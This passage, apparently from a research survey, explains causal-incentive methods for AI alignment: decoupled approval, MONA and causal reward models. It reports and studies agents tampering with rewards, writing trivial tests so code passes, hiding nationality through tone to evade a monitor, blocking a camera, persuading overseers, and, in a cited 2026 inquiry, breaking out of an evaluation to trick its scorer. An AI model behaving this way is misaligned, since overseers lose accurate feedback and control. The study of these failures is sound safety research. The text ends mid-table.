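instrumental control incentive:  D → ... → X → ... → U
impact incentive:                D → ... → X    and    D → ... → U
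```

An impact incentive on X is possible exactly when paths lead from D to both X and a utility node, even if no path leads from X to the utility. If no path leads from D to X, then X has the same value under every policy and the distance is zero. If no path leads from D to any utility node, every policy is optimal, including the baseline, which is at zero distance from itself. If both paths exist, one can build a model in which the agent chooses 0 or 1 and both X and U copy the choice. An optimal agent chooses 1, so X differs from its value under a baseline that always chooses 0.

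The next table applies both definitions to the earlier examples under the corrected objective. The baseline is the longsword opponent or the cat posts, and any change in ranking or opinion counts as exceeding the threshold.

| Example | Instrumental control incentive over ranking or opinion? | Impact incentive? |
|---|---|---|
| Two swords | No | No |
| Mace, if knowledge determines purchases | No | Yes |
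| Pandas, first click with probability 0.4 | No | No |
| Pandas, first click with probability 0.6 | No | Yes |

The first row also shows a gap in the wider concept. An impact incentive requires every optimal policy to change the variable. With two swords the baseline is already optimal, so there is no impact incentive, yet the system could still choose the Sword of Doom and mislead every newcomer. The results also depend on the baseline. In the third example, if the baseline were the panda posts, an agent that showed cats would count as having an impact on its readers.

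The graphical criterion for an impact incentive is easy to satisfy. Any agent that can affect its own utility meets half of it, so the graph can rule out an impact incentive only over variables the agent cannot affect. The criterion will nearly always allow an impact incentive when the agent is a recommender and the variable is its users' opinions, or when the agent is a game seller and the variable is its players' beliefs.

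Carey notes that if another player observes a policy and responds to it strategically, the two policies may affect each other by routes missing from the original graph. For instance, skilled players might notice that owning a mace gets them matched with easy opponents and buy maces for that reason, although no arrow leads from the choice of a newcomer's opponent to a skilled player's purchases.

### Not intending an effect and preventing it

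Carey also compares instrumental control incentives with intention. Under one test, based on earlier work by Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner, an agent intends an effect if a worse policy would have done as well as the agent's own had that effect been guaranteed anyway. With two swords and the ordinary reward, the longsword opponent earns 5. If newcomers were going to overrate the Sword of Doom regardless, that opponent would earn 20, so the system intends to change the ranking. Under the corrected objective, guaranteeing the change would add nothing to the score, so the system does not intend it.

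This test uses the agent's own beliefs, so a system that wrongly attributes mace sales to knowledge intends to teach people to use maces and does not intend to mislead them. That distinction may matter to someone assigning blame, but either way a newcomer pays 20 for a weapon no better than one costing 5.

Designers who want to prevent the effect can penalise it:

```
utility − λ × distance(X, baseline value of X)
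```

In the version of Holtman's example where 60 per cent of readers click on the first panda link, the panda posts earn 3.0 actual clicks. A penalty of 4 for every reader whose opinion changes reduces this to 3.0 − 0.6 × 4 = 0.6, so the agent chooses cats, which it did not do under the path-specific objective. But the designers must decide how many clicks to deduct for each changed opinion, and the penalty also gives the agent the usual incentive to keep opinions from changing.

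Carey suggests that the choice should depend on what the designers fear. If they worry that the recommender will manipulate its users, a path-specific objective is the better choice. If they worry that political content creators are drawing users into extremism, removing the recommender's own incentive to manipulate users is not enough. The designers may want the recommender to suppress such content, and a penalty on drift gives it an incentive to do so.

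Penalizing each person's change also requires knowing what that person would have believed under the baseline policy, which no experiment can show. Carey points out that one can instead compare the distribution of beliefs under the two policies, which experiments can measure. But this comparison misses changes that cancel out. If a recommender turned a thousand cat lovers into panda lovers and a thousand panda lovers into cat lovers, the distribution would stay the same.

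### Deciding what counts as the agent

Even if the causal diagram shows every variable in the world correctly, the result can depend on which part of a system we call the agent. Carey gives an example, which he credits to Paul Christiano, of a program that uses Q-learning, meaning that it learns to estimate the reward that will follow each action and then picks the action with the highest estimate. In Holtman's original example, the program would learn from experience that panda posts lead to 2.0 clicks and cat posts to 0.97, so it would show pandas.

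One can draw this program in two ways. The first graph treats the whole program as the agent, with clicks as its utility. The second treats only the part that picks the highest estimate as the agent, with the estimate as its utility:

```
first graph:   posts → opinions → clicks (utility)
second graph:  posts → opinions → clicks
               posts → estimate (utility)
```

The first graph shows an instrumental control incentive over opinions. The second does not, because no path leads from opinions to the estimate, so the change in opinions counts as a side effect. Yet both graphs describe the same program showing the same posts, and the estimate for pandas is high only because panda posts change people's opinions. Carey concludes that harmful influence may be finely tuned to an agent's objective even where the graph shows no instrumental control incentive. He mentions research on more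 principled ways to decide which variables are decisions, but these methods also depend on prior choices about how to describe the system.

The criterion for an impact incentive gives the same result for both graphs, because in each the posts affect opinions and the utility. To measure the influence directly, the game's owners could assign some newcomers to random opponents, let the system match the rest, and ask both groups to rank the weapons afterwards. The difference in their average rankings is a total effect, so estimating it requires no nested counterfactual and no decision about where the agent begins. The difference would not show whether the system changed the rankings as a means to higher sales or as a side effect.

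## A supervisor's approval: cutting the path from later outcomes to reward

To correct the game seller's objective, its designers needed to know what newcomers would have bought with their original opinions, which they could not learn from the sales data. Two other training methods avoid such estimates by basing the reward on approval, a supervisor's judgement of how useful each action is likely to be. Training teaches the agent to seek the most approval at the current step, regardless of what it might earn later. Because approval already takes long-term consequences into account, the agent can plan well without adding up later rewards.

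### Asking about a different action

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) designed the older method, decoupled approval, for agents that can corrupt their own feedback (*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*). Suppose an agent can either do its task, which deserves a score of 1, or press a button, which deserves 0 but adds 10 to the next score the supervisor enters. If the supervisor always scores the action just taken, the task earns 1 and the button earns 10, so training favours the button.

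The agent could instead propose each action and wait for a score before acting. The button could not then affect its own score, but a person would have to respond at every step. Decoupled approval has a similar effect without the wait:

1. Draw two actions independently from the agent's current policy.
2. Carry out the first.
3. Ask the supervisor to score the second, and record the score with any corruption that the first action caused.
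4. Update the policy as if the recorded score were the reward for the second action.

If the agent currently chooses each action half the time, the average scores are:

| Action the supervisor scores | Score if it is the action taken | Score if drawn separately |
|---|---|---|
| Do the task | 1 | 1 + 5 = 6 |
| Press the button | 0 + 10 = 10 | 0 + 5 = 5 |

The button still corrupts the feedback, but it now adds the same amount to both averages, so the task keeps its lead of one point.

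The general argument takes one line. Let k be the action the supervisor scores, δ(k) its true approval and c the corruption. Let g(k) be the change in the policy's parameters that makes k more likely (the gradient of its log-probability). The expected update is then:

```
E[(δ(k) + c) g(k)] = E[δ(k) g(k)] + E[c] E[g(k)] = E[δ(k) g(k)]
```

The first step holds because c depends on the action taken, which is independent of k. The second holds because the action probabilities always add up to 1, so g(k) averages to zero. On average, therefore, the agent learns as it would from uncorrupted feedback.

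Drawing the actions separately is not enough with Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of each action's score. The policy changes during training and influences both draws, so it is a confounder, like the difficulty of the coding tasks. Suppose the agent presses the button 90 per cent of the time in the first half of training and 10 per cent in the second. Within each half, the task scores one point more than the button. But most questions about the button come in the first half, when corruption is common, so the button's average score over all of training is 8.2, while the task's is 2.8.

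Uesato and his co-authors correct for this by giving larger updates to actions that the agent rarely asks about. In the example, this weights the two halves equally and gives averages of 5 for the button and 6 for the task. They ran a two-action problem of this kind 100 times. With the correction, the agent ranked the right action first on more than 80 per cent of steps in 98 runs. It did so in 15 runs without the correction and in no runs without separate draws.

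### Apples and loose blocks

The main experiments used REALab, a simulated 3D world in which an agent collects apples. Small apples are worth 1, and a large one behind a locked door is worth 10 and ends the episode. The agent receives its score as the distance between two blocks on the floor, so it can change that score by moving a block. The researchers counted an episode as tampering if the received score ever differed from the true score by more than 10.

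| Training | Episodes with tampering | Average value of apples |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rewards, read from the blocks | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Ordinary rewards, delivered securely | 6% | 14.8 |

An agent with secure rewards gains nothing by moving the blocks, so the 6 per cent in the last row is a rough estimate of how often agents move them by accident. Decoupled approval had the same rate, but most of the improvement came from short-sighted training on approval, before decoupling was added. An agent trained this way had no reason to seek out the blocks, but it threw them when its route to the apples led past them. The two approval rows use policy gradients, the kind of update in the formula above. With Q-learning, decoupling reduced tampering from 26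 to 12 per cent, compared with 6 per cent under policy gradients.

The penalty failed even though the detector had caught all the tampering by an agent it was not trained on. An agent trained against the detector learned to move each block a little at a time, and it tampered undetected in 46 per cent of episodes.

These results provide little evidence about human supervisors. The approval came from a neural network that had already learned the task from secure rewards, and each figure averages only two training runs. With decoupling, a supervisor also has to judge actions that nobody carried out, which may be harder.

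The proof also assumes that corruption affects every question equally, which Uesato and colleagues consider too strong an assumption for many real settings. If the coding assistant flatters a rater who then becomes more generous about everything, decoupled approval cancels the effect. But a persuasive report might convince the rater that good engineers always write confidently. This would raise the scores of persuasive reports in particular, so the assistant would learn to write more of them.

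### Replacing later rewards with a prediction

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), short for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, also trains on approval one step at a time, but the supervisor, called the overseer, judges the action the agent actually takes. The method is meant to prevent exploits that take several steps, in which an early action earns little by itself but makes a later reward easier to get.

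Let A1 be the agent's first action, S1 the situation it produces, R1 the immediate reward and V1 the overseer's approval. S2 and R2 are the next situation and reward. The paths from the first action to what training maximises are:

```
ordinary training:  A1 → S1 → R1
                    A1 → S1 → S2 → R2

MONA:               A1 → S1 → R1
                    A1 → S1 → V1
```

A1 still affects S2 and R2, but R2 is no longer a utility node for the choice of A1, so the path through S2 to R2 is no longer part of the objective. The graphical criterion then implies that the agent has no instrumental control incentive over S2 or R2 when it chooses A1, but it still has one over S1, R1 and V1.

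A path-specific objective removes the agent's influence through a variable that the designers have labeled delicate. MONA removes influence through everything that happens after the current step, so the designers don't have to list which variables need protecting or estimate what values they would have taken under another action.

Suppose the coding assistant now works in two steps, and its first step is either to fix a bug or to write a note that discourages the rater from checking the code. With fictional scores:

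| First step | Approval | Reward at the second step | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix the bug | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| Write the note | 1 | 9 | 10 |

The assistant writes the note under ordinary training, which maximises the total, but fixes the bug under MONA, which compares 3 with 1 at the first step.

A MONA agent's performance depends on the approval it receives. Suppose the approval for an action equals the later reward an expert could expect to earn from the new situation. At each step, the agent then picks the action that would be best if the expert took over afterwards. Farquhar et al. prove that such an agent does at least as well as the expert, so its policy is optimal if the expert's is.

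### Tests, loans and a camera

The researchers compared the two methods in three environments, giving both the same feedback in each. The first two use the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash and have two steps.

In the first environment, the model writes ten tests for a programming problem and then writes code to pass them. Another language model checks that the tests are valid and correct, but not that they cover the whole problem. The reward for the code depends mainly on the share of these tests the code passes, and this reward counts ten times as much as the reward for the tests.

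After about 500 steps of ordinary training, the model typically wrote the same trivial test ten times. For a problem about sorting a list, every test used an already sorted list, and the code returned its input unchanged. The MONA model wrote code that sorted the list. Over ten training runs of each method, MONA earned less training reward but did better on hidden tests. The researchers had instructed the model to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement, and they believe this affected its learning in subtle ways.

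In the second environment, the model summarises a loan application and then accepts or rejects it using only the summary. It is supposed to ignore the applicant's nationality, and a monitor penalises summaries that mention it. In the invented data, cash flow indicates the right decision 70 per cent of the time, while nationality indicates it every time. Since a right decision earns 1 and a wrong one loses 1, the best average score without using nationality is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

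Ordinary training produced scores above 0.4 with almost no penalties. The model described the finances of English applicants more gloomily than those of otherwise identical Welsh applicants, and used the tone to decide. An intervention on nationality that left the rest of the application unchanged confirmed this. The ordinary model's score fell sharply, while the MONA model's stayed close to 0.4.

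The monitor may not have caused this behavior, even though the model appears to have learned to evade it. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's sign, so that it rewarded mentions of nationality, and the ordinary model still conveyed nationality through tone. They suspect that the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before this training.

The third environment is a four-by-four board with two boxes and a hole. The agent should push one box into the hole, and a camera ends the episode when it detects this. The agent can earn twice the reward by first blocking the camera with a box and then pushing both boxes in. The approval came from a policy that pushes in only one box. Agents that planned one step ahead behaved as intended, while those that planned far enough ahead learned to block the camera.

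*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) gives figures for neural-network agents in this environment. Ordinary training led to the exploit in 91.5 per cent of cases and the intended behaviour in 7.7 per cent. With MONA, the figures were 0.0 and 99.9 per cent. These results confirm the published comparison, but they come from data that the original team released, not from a new training run. In the original experiments, MONA also corrected agents that started out always blocking the camera, so it can remove the exploit as well as keep agents from discovering it.

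The team also built an auction environment in which they hoped ordinary training would lead two agents to collude. The agents tried several ways of colluding but settled on honest bidding under both methods, so the comparison was inconclusive.

### How outcomes can return through the approval

MONA works only if the approval is a prediction. If the overseer waits to see what happens and scores the first action accordingly, the approval carries the later outcome back into training, and the incentive returns:

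```
A1 → S1 → S2 → V1
```

Farquhar and his co-authors showed this with the loans. They had a fixed copy of the model make the decision from each summary and used the result as the summary's approval. The agent being trained could not coordinate with its later self, but it still learned to write summaries whose tone led the fixed copy to the decision that nationality indicated.

They list six ways to produce approval, roughly in order from the safest to the least safe:

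| How the overseer judges an action | Exploits that training can still reward |
|---|---|
| Predicts whether it would help the overseer finish the task | Those that look useful to the overseer |
| Predicts whether it will help the agent finish the task | Those that look useful to the overseer |
| Asks a prediction market or a research team | Those the forecasters foresee but do not report |
| Finishes the task, in a simulator or for real, and observes the result | Those the overseer completes without noticing |
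| Lets the agent finish it in a simulator | Those that work in the simulator |
| Lets the agent finish it for real | All those that ordinary training rewards |

The prediction market shows how an exploit can return unnoticed. Traders who spotted the hidden nationality in a loan summary would correctly predict a high score. The overseer would then approve the summary without knowing why the traders were confident.

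Most overseers will have to be people or trained models, whose foresight is imperfect. When Farquhar and his co-authors added random noise to the approval on the board, agents had to plan further ahead to do the task. Even with a lot of noise, some planning horizons gave good performance without the exploit. But the researchers could find those horizons only because they knew what the exploit was. The designer of a real system would have to guess the horizon and err on the short side.

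Heath tried approval from a trained model. One classifier estimated the probability of the intended behaviour and another the probability of the exploit, and the approval was the difference between them. The best run showed no exploits, but the agent did the task as intended only 11.9 per cent of the time. It trained for 1,536 steps, against about a million in the original experiments, and Heath ran most settings only once. An agent that usually fails has little opportunity to cheat, so the result does not show that trained approval is safe. Longer training might produce either the intended behaviour or the exploit.

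### Exploits within a single step

MONA has no effect on an exploit that the agent can complete in one step. In the programming environment, the model could still write code that recognised each test and returned the expected answer. The original coding assistant writes one report and receives one rating, so there is no later reward to remove, and it can still raise its rating through persuasion.

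How much the method prevents therefore depends on what counts as a step. If each message is a step, MONA removes the incentive to build a rater's trust in one message and abuse it in the next. If a step is a whole day's work, both happen within the same step, so the incentive remains. Farquhar and colleagues advise making steps no larger than the overseer can evaluate accurately, but acknowledge that this could severely constrain agents much more capable than people.

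Shorter horizons are usually safer, but not always. An agent can find the first part of an exploit by chance, because that part happens to earn approval for some other reason. A model that already tends to pursue exploits may also continue to do so after MONA has removed the reward for them.

### What the overseer cannot foresee

An agent trained with MONA does not learn strategies whose value the overseer cannot see, even when they are good. The paper's example is a move by AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, in its 2016 match against Lee Sedol. Top players thought it was a blunder, and its value became clear only later. An overseer would probably have given the move low approval, and training with MONA would have taught the program not to play it.

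In Go this would be a pure loss, because the rules define winning exactly. When the reward is only a rough measure of what people want, an incomprehensible strategy with a high score may be brilliant or an exploit, and the overseer cannot tell which. In early 2025, Farquhar and his co-authors thought MONA was probably unnecessary for systems at the time, because developers could still detect exploits and adjust the reward. They proposed it for systems whose exploits people could no longer detect.

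### Winning approval by persuasion

The agent still has an instrumental control incentive over the approval itself. In the two-step example, the assistant trained with MONA chose the bug fix because the note earned an approval of only 1. If the assistant could word the note so convincingly that the overseer gave it 4, MONA would train it to write the note. Letting the agent explain its actions may help the overseer judge them, but it also gives the agent a chance to persuade the overseer.

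*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security (2025)* likewise accepts that a very powerful agent could exploit approval, but maintains that short-sighted training greatly reduces the scope for exploits. That seems right for exploits that need preparation. Protection against persuasion within one step depends entirely on the overseer's judgement, as it did with ordinary ratings.

### Illegitimate routes through the world

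In the gridworld with rocks and diamonds, the designers could accept any route to the reward through the state of the world, because the agent could move nothing but the rocks and diamonds. Farquhar and his co-authors imagine an agent that earns rewards for making money and discovers that it can send people ransomware, which locks their files until they pay. The money is real and the reward function records it correctly, so the agent has not tampered with its reward. Its route to the reward runs entirely through the state of the world but involves committing a crime.

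If the developer adds a scanner for malicious code and penalises the agent for any it finds, ordinary training may teach the agent to compress the code so that the scanner misses it. Under MONA, compressing the code earns no extra reward unless the overseer thinks it is useful, even if the overseer has never thought of ransomware.

The same issue has since arisen in a real case. Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which summarises an inquiry with METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reports that agents that broke out of an evaluation spent days trying to trick its scorer into accepting cheats. Their path to a higher score ran partly through computers outside the evaluation, which a causal graph would normally include in the state of the world. A designer who approved every path through that state would have approved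 the break-in. To exclude it, the designer has to divide the state into parts the agent may and may not use, or have an overseer judge each step.

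## Answer length and answer quality: causal reward models for language models

Most supervisors do not have time to judge every step of an agent's work. Developers of language models therefore train a second network, called a reward model, to predict people's judgements, and use its scores as the reward. This gives the language model another way to earn reward without doing better work. It can exploit any feature that the reward model wrongly associates with quality, even one that would not impress a person.

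### How length enters the score

To train a reward model, developers collect comparisons in which somebody reads a prompt and two answers and picks the better answer. The network gives the answers scores s1 and s2, and a standard formula, the Bradley–Terry model, turns these into a probability:

```
P(the person prefers the first answer) = 1 / (1 + exp(s2 − s1))
```

If two answers have equal scores, each has a predicted 50 per cent chance of being preferred, and a lead of two points raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to 88 per cent. Training adjusts the network to make the choices people made as probable as possible.

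The records contain people's choices but not their reasons. If careful writers produce answers that are both accurate and long, longer answers will win more often, and a network that scores longer answers higher will predict the choices better. Formatting, a confident tone and agreement with the user can raise an answer's score in the same way.

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, draw the reward model's graph with two paths:

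```
prompt and answer → relevant features   → score
prompt and answer → irrelevant features → score
```

Relevant features include factual accuracy, and irrelevant ones include length and flattering phrases. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) adds the assumption that, given the prompt and the relevant features, the irrelevant ones don't affect an answer's true quality. The graph for true quality therefore lacks the second path, and a causal reward model is an attempt to remove that path from the score as well.

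The extra path does little harm as long as long answers are better on average. But a language model trained on the scores can lengthen its answers without improving them. This breaks the correlation that the reward model learned, much as a recommender changes the users whose clicks it learned from.

### A worked example

A small linear model shows how length gets a positive weight when it has no effect on anyone's judgement. Let U be a common cause, such as how much the writer cares about the question. It raises both the quality C and the length L of an answer. People judge by quality alone, and their judgement is J. The reward model sees the length and a noisy measure of quality, M:

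```
C = U + N_C
L = U + N_L
M = C + N_M
J = 2C + N_J
```

U and the four noise terms are independent, with mean zero and variance 1. It follows that M has variance 3, L has variance 2, and their covariance is 1. The covariance with J is 4 for M and 2 for L. Least squares, which finds the weights a and b that make aM + bL the best prediction of J, solves two equations:

```
3a +  b = 4
 a + 2b = 2        so a = 1.2 and b = 0.4
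```

Length gets a weight of 0.4 because it is a second clue to quality. If the measure M is low but the answer is long, the writer probably cared, so the low measurement may be partly an error. This inference is sound for answers people wrote in the ordinary way. But a language model that pads an answer by five units gains two points without changing the judgement J.

More data would not reduce this weight, since 0.4 is the correct weight for prediction. Leaving length out would make the predictions slightly worse, raising the unexplained variance from 3.4 to 3.67. A developer who tests the reward model only on more comparisons from the same source will therefore find that using length helps.

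### Does adjusting for length repair the score?

Fokoué (2026), in *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence*, simulates a model of this form and gets a length weight of about 0.53. He then applies double machine learning, which subtracts from two variables whatever a third predicts about them and compares the remainders. He reports that removing the influence of length from both the quality measure and the judgement gives a causal reward model with a length weight of about zero.

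The numbers above allow us to check this. Length predicts 0.5L of the quality measure and 1.0L of the judgement, so the remainders are M − 0.5L and J − L. Their covariance is 3 and the first has variance 2.5, so the weight on quality is 3 / 2.5 = 1.2, exactly as before. To predict the judgement, we have to add back the part that length predicted:

```
L + 1.2 × (M − 0.5L) = 1.2M + 0.4L
```

This is the original score, because the adjustment has changed neither weight. A developer can keep the term 1.2M and discard the rest, and the resulting score will ignore length, as Fokoué's does. But it ignores length because the developer discarded the rest, which they could have done without the adjustment.

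Nor can the data justify the decision. Consider a rival model in which M measures quality exactly and people do care about length:

```
M = U + noise of variance 2
L = U + noise of variance 1
J = 1.2M + 0.4L + noise of variance 3.4
```

If all the terms follow normal distributions, the rival model produces the same records of M, L and J as the first. But lengthening an answer raises the judgement by 0.4 per unit in the rival model and has no effect in the first, so the effect of length cannot be identified from these records. Fokoué knows the effect is zero because he set it to zero in the simulation.

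Three kinds of information would help. With an exact measure of C, least squares would give quality a weight of 2 and length a weight of 0. A record of U would let the developer adjust for the common cause, and length would again get a weight of 0. The developer could also lengthen answers at random, without changing their content, and ask people to judge them. Length would then get a weight of 0 if the first model were true and 0.4 if the rival model were true.

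Fokoué also proposes randomly assigned templates that fix an answer's format independently of its content. He would use them as an instrument, meaning a variable that affects people's judgement only by changing the answer's quality. A template that changes only the format doesn't meet this condition. It would be more useful for testing directly whether format affects judgement.

### Training on rewritten answers

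Srivastava and colleagues try to get the missing information from a language model. In their method, CROME, the language model lists the features that should matter for a prompt. It then rewrites answers to make one of these features better or worse, for example by inserting a factual error. The reward model learns from these pairs to score the better version higher.

A second set of pairs discourages the reward model from relying on anything else. CROME takes two answers and attaches them to an unrelated question. For instance, two explanations of how to sort a list might appear under a question about baking bread. Neither answers the question, so the pair is labeled a tie, and training penalizes the reward model if it prefers the longer one. The developers don't need to list the irrelevant features, but they have to hope that a network that learns to ignore length in useless answers will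 also ignore it in useful ones.

The researchers trained reward models on UltraFeedback, a public collection of comparisons, and used Gemini 2.0 Flash as the rewriter. They compared CROME with ordinary training and with RRM, an earlier method that also adds artificial comparisons. The table shows how accurate models built on Gemma-2-9B were on RewardBench, a set of answer pairs in which the better answer is known.

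| Training | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.9% | 63.6% | 77.5% | 85.9% | 81.2% |
| RRM | 97.1% | 71.1% | 74.7% | 87.3% | 82.5% |
| CROME | 97.5% | 72.3% | 87.1% | 94.4% | 87.8% |

Part of this gain seems to come from the rewriting model's own knowledge. CROME's lead over RRM fell from 5.3 points to 2.6 when a weaker model, Gemma-3-27B, did the rewriting.

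A second test, reWordBench, changes the wording of the prompts and answers but not their meaning, for example by paraphrasing them or adding irrelevant text. CROME did better than the other models on 21 of the 23 kinds of change. But most of the sensitivity to wording remained after training, since CROME's accuracy was still about 20 per cent lower than on RewardBench, compared with about 22 per cent lower for RRM.

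The researchers also used the reward models to pick the best of several answers and asked GPT-4 to compare the picks. With four answers, GPT-4 preferred CROME's pick in 28 per cent of cases and the ordinary model's pick in 14 per cent. With 32 answers, the figures were 45 and 22 per cent. CROME therefore kept its advantage of about two to one under stronger selection but did not extend it.

Srivastava and colleagues prove that, under ideal conditions, training on such rewrites recovers the true effects of the relevant features even when there are many irrelevant ones. One condition is that changing a relevant feature never changes an irrelevant one. They acknowledge that real rewrites break this condition, because making an answer clearer may also change its length. A paraphrase meant to change only the style may also alter the content. The ideal rewrite is a counterfactual, the same answer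 with only one feature changed, which a language model can only approximate.

### Measuring an effect with imperfect rewrites

*RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) addresses this problem and aims to measure how much an existing reward model responds to a feature. When a language model shortens a long answer, it may also fix typing errors or add polish, so the change in score would include the effect of those edits as well as the effect of length.

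The solution is to rewrite twice. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the reward model gives 0.5 points for length and 1 point for the rewriter's polish:

| Version | Long? | Polished? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Yes | No | 5.0 |
| Rewritten to be short | No | Yes | 5.5 |
| Rewritten again to be long | Yes | Yes | 6.0 |

Comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests that the reward model prefers shorter answers by half a point. Both rewrites have the rewriter's polish, so comparing them gives the correct figure, a half-point preference for longer answers. This second comparison works only if the rewriter's unwanted changes affect both versions equally. If the second rewrite added more polish, or added repetition that the original did not contain, the estimate would include the effect of those changes.

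*RATE* estimates the effect of a feature on the score. In the worked example, it could reveal the weight of 0.4 on length, but not whether the right weight is zero, because that depends on how people judge.

### Splitting the network's representation

Yang and colleagues avoid rewriting altogether. A reward model converts a prompt and answer into a long list of numbers, from which it computes the score. Their method, CausalRM, converts this list into two shorter ones. Training then has four aims:

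- The score uses only the first list, which should predict people's choices.
- A second predictor tries to guess the choices from the second list, while the rest of the network learns to make it fail.
- The two lists together should be enough to reconstruct the original.
- A penalty limits how much information each list carries.

The hope is that the first list will contain the relevant features and the second the irrelevant ones, without anyone having to label them.

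The researchers tested CausalRM on mathematics, using correct and incorrect solutions, and on dialogue, using people's comparisons of helpful and harmless answers. They compared it with an ordinary reward model, GoalRM and InfoRM. On benchmarks unlike the training data, CausalRM picked the better answer in 85.6 per cent of mathematics pairs, against 83.0 per cent for the ordinary model, the best of the three baselines. On dialogue, it picked the better answer in 62.3 per cent of pairs, against 60.7 per cent for GoalRM, the best baseline there. A language model trained on CausalRM's scores solved 74.0 per cent of problems like those in training, compared with 72.5 per cent for one trained with GoalRM and 67.8 per cent for one trained with the ordinary reward model.

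To test sensitivity to a meaningless phrase, the researchers added "Sure, here is the response:" to 80 per cent of the preferred dialogue answers in the training data and 20 per cent of the rejected ones. In the test data, they added it to both kinds equally often. The ordinary model's accuracy was 11.4 points lower than after training on clean data, while CausalRM's was 1.7 points lower.

They also grouped correct mathematics solutions by length and measured how much the average score varied between groups. The standard deviation was 0.03 for CausalRM, compared with 0.12 and 0.09 for two methods whose designers specify in advance that length should be ignored. Scores from the ordinary model and the other baselines also varied more than CausalRM's, and they tended to be lower for long solutions.

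This test is reasonable when all the solutions are correct, because correctness is the main relevant feature and it is held fixed. The test would be misleading for ordinary answers. In the worked example, longer answers are better, so a perfect score of 2C rises by one point on average for each unit of length. A score with the same average at every length, such as 1.2M − 0.6L, would reward the language model for cutting its answers short.

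The strongest evidence comes from an intervention in which the researchers changed only the final answer of each solution, making correct answers wrong and wrong answers correct. CausalRM's score moved in the right direction in about 86 per cent of cases, compared with about 64 per cent for the ordinary model and 70 per cent for GoalRM. The final answer is a relevant feature that one can edit by itself, so this test needs no assumptions about a rewriter.

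It is less clear why the method works. If something helps predict people's choices, training keeps it in the first list and removes it from the second. In the worked example, length helps predict the judgement even when the quality measure is known, so this rule would keep length in the first list. The limit on information may remove weak clues like length, but it could equally remove weak clues to quality.

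Yang and colleagues prove that one can recover the relevant features, up to a reversible relabelling, from data gathered in several environments that differ only in their irrelevant features. The proof requires the relevant features to have the same distribution in every environment. Nothing in CausalRM's training enforces this, and the training data have no environment labels, so the theorem doesn't explain the results. Yang and colleagues accept that recovering true causes from recorded preferences alone remains an open problem.

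### Reconstructing the prompt from the answer

Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, start from a different graph. The prompt contains an intention, and the answer is the product of that intention and of other influences, such as wordiness, that have nothing to do with the prompt:

```
prompt → intention → answer
other influences   → answer
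```

If an answer serves the intention, one should be able to work out the prompt from it. The researchers trained a decoder to reconstruct prompts from answers, using 20,000 prompts with four answers each. The four answers share an intention but differ in style, so the decoder learns to rely on what they have in common. Its reconstruction error measures how far an answer strays from the intention, and the researchers take this error into account when training the reward model.

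The decoder rated people's preferred answers above longer or more flattering rewrites 87.7 per cent of the time. It rated preferred answers above rejected ones 48.7 per cent of the time, which is no better than chance. It therefore measures whether an answer is on topic, and people's comparisons are still needed to determine which on-topic answer is better.

Adding this signal to a reward model built on Gemma-2-9B raised accuracy on RewardBench from 83.2 to 86.8 per cent, against 85.9 for RRM. On a smaller model RRM did better, with 75.5 per cent against 74.5. The researchers also borrowed double rewriting to compare a lengthened version of an answer with a version shortened again. A reward model indifferent to length should score about 50 per cent on this test. The ordinary model scored 24.6 per cent and the new one 48.0.

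Accuracy on safety questions fell from 89.7 to 88.2 per cent on the larger model and from 83.2 to 79.1 per cent on the smaller one. When a prompt asks for something harmful, the best answer is a refusal, which does not serve the prompt's intention. Lu and colleagues switch the signal off in extreme cases, but this only partly solves the problem. They also assume that the other influences are independent of the intention. This assumption fails for length whenever some questions call for longer answers than others.

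### When the people who ask also judge

So far the common cause has affected the answers. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, point out that another can affect the people. Companies often collect comparisons from users who write their own prompts, so a user's aims influence both the question and the verdict:

```
user's aim → prompt → answers
user's aim → judgement
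```

Medical experts, for example, may ask about specialised topics and also prefer answers full of technical terms. A reward model trained on their choices could learn to favour jargon in answers about rare diseases, even when the person asking is a frightened patient.

If the developer knows each user's aim, adjusting for it is possible in principle, as it was for the difficulty of the coding tasks. But the adjustment requires users with each aim to judge every kind of prompt. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested what happens when they don't. They used a public dataset in which some people wrote ordinary requests and judged the answers for helpfulness, while others tried to provoke harmful answers and judged them for harmlessness. An augmented version adds artificial judgements, so that every pair of answers has a verdict under both aims. This let the researchers vary one number:

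```
ρ = P(the type of prompt matches the user's aim)
```

At ρ = 0.5, the type of prompt is independent of the user's aim. At ρ = 1, as in the original dataset, users judge only prompts that match their aim. So a higher ρ means less overlap between the two groups.

The researchers trained three kinds of reward model at six values of ρ and told each model which aim applied. They then tested the models on mismatched cases, such as a user concerned with harmlessness judging an ordinary request. Accuracy on these cases fell as ρ rose. A model with a separate output for each aim did better than one that took the aim as an extra input. Adding a training step that removes information about the aim from the network's shared representation improved accuracy further. But at ρ = 1, none of the three designs could make up for the missing judgements, and all scored just under 55 per cent, where guessing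 would give 50.

Unlike most real reward models, these had information about users' aims, which companies seldom know. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar suggest asking users for their reasons or inferring their aims from their history. Assigning prompts to people at random would remove the confounding, but people with different aims could still disagree about the same answer.

A second experiment shows that the features of answers can also overlap too little. The researchers generated judgements from two scores, giving truthfulness a weight of one quarter and instruction-following three quarters. They varied the correlation between the scores in the training data, then tested on answers where it was negative.

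| Correlation in training | 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with the same correlation | 69.3% | 68.3% | 67.8% | 67.6% |
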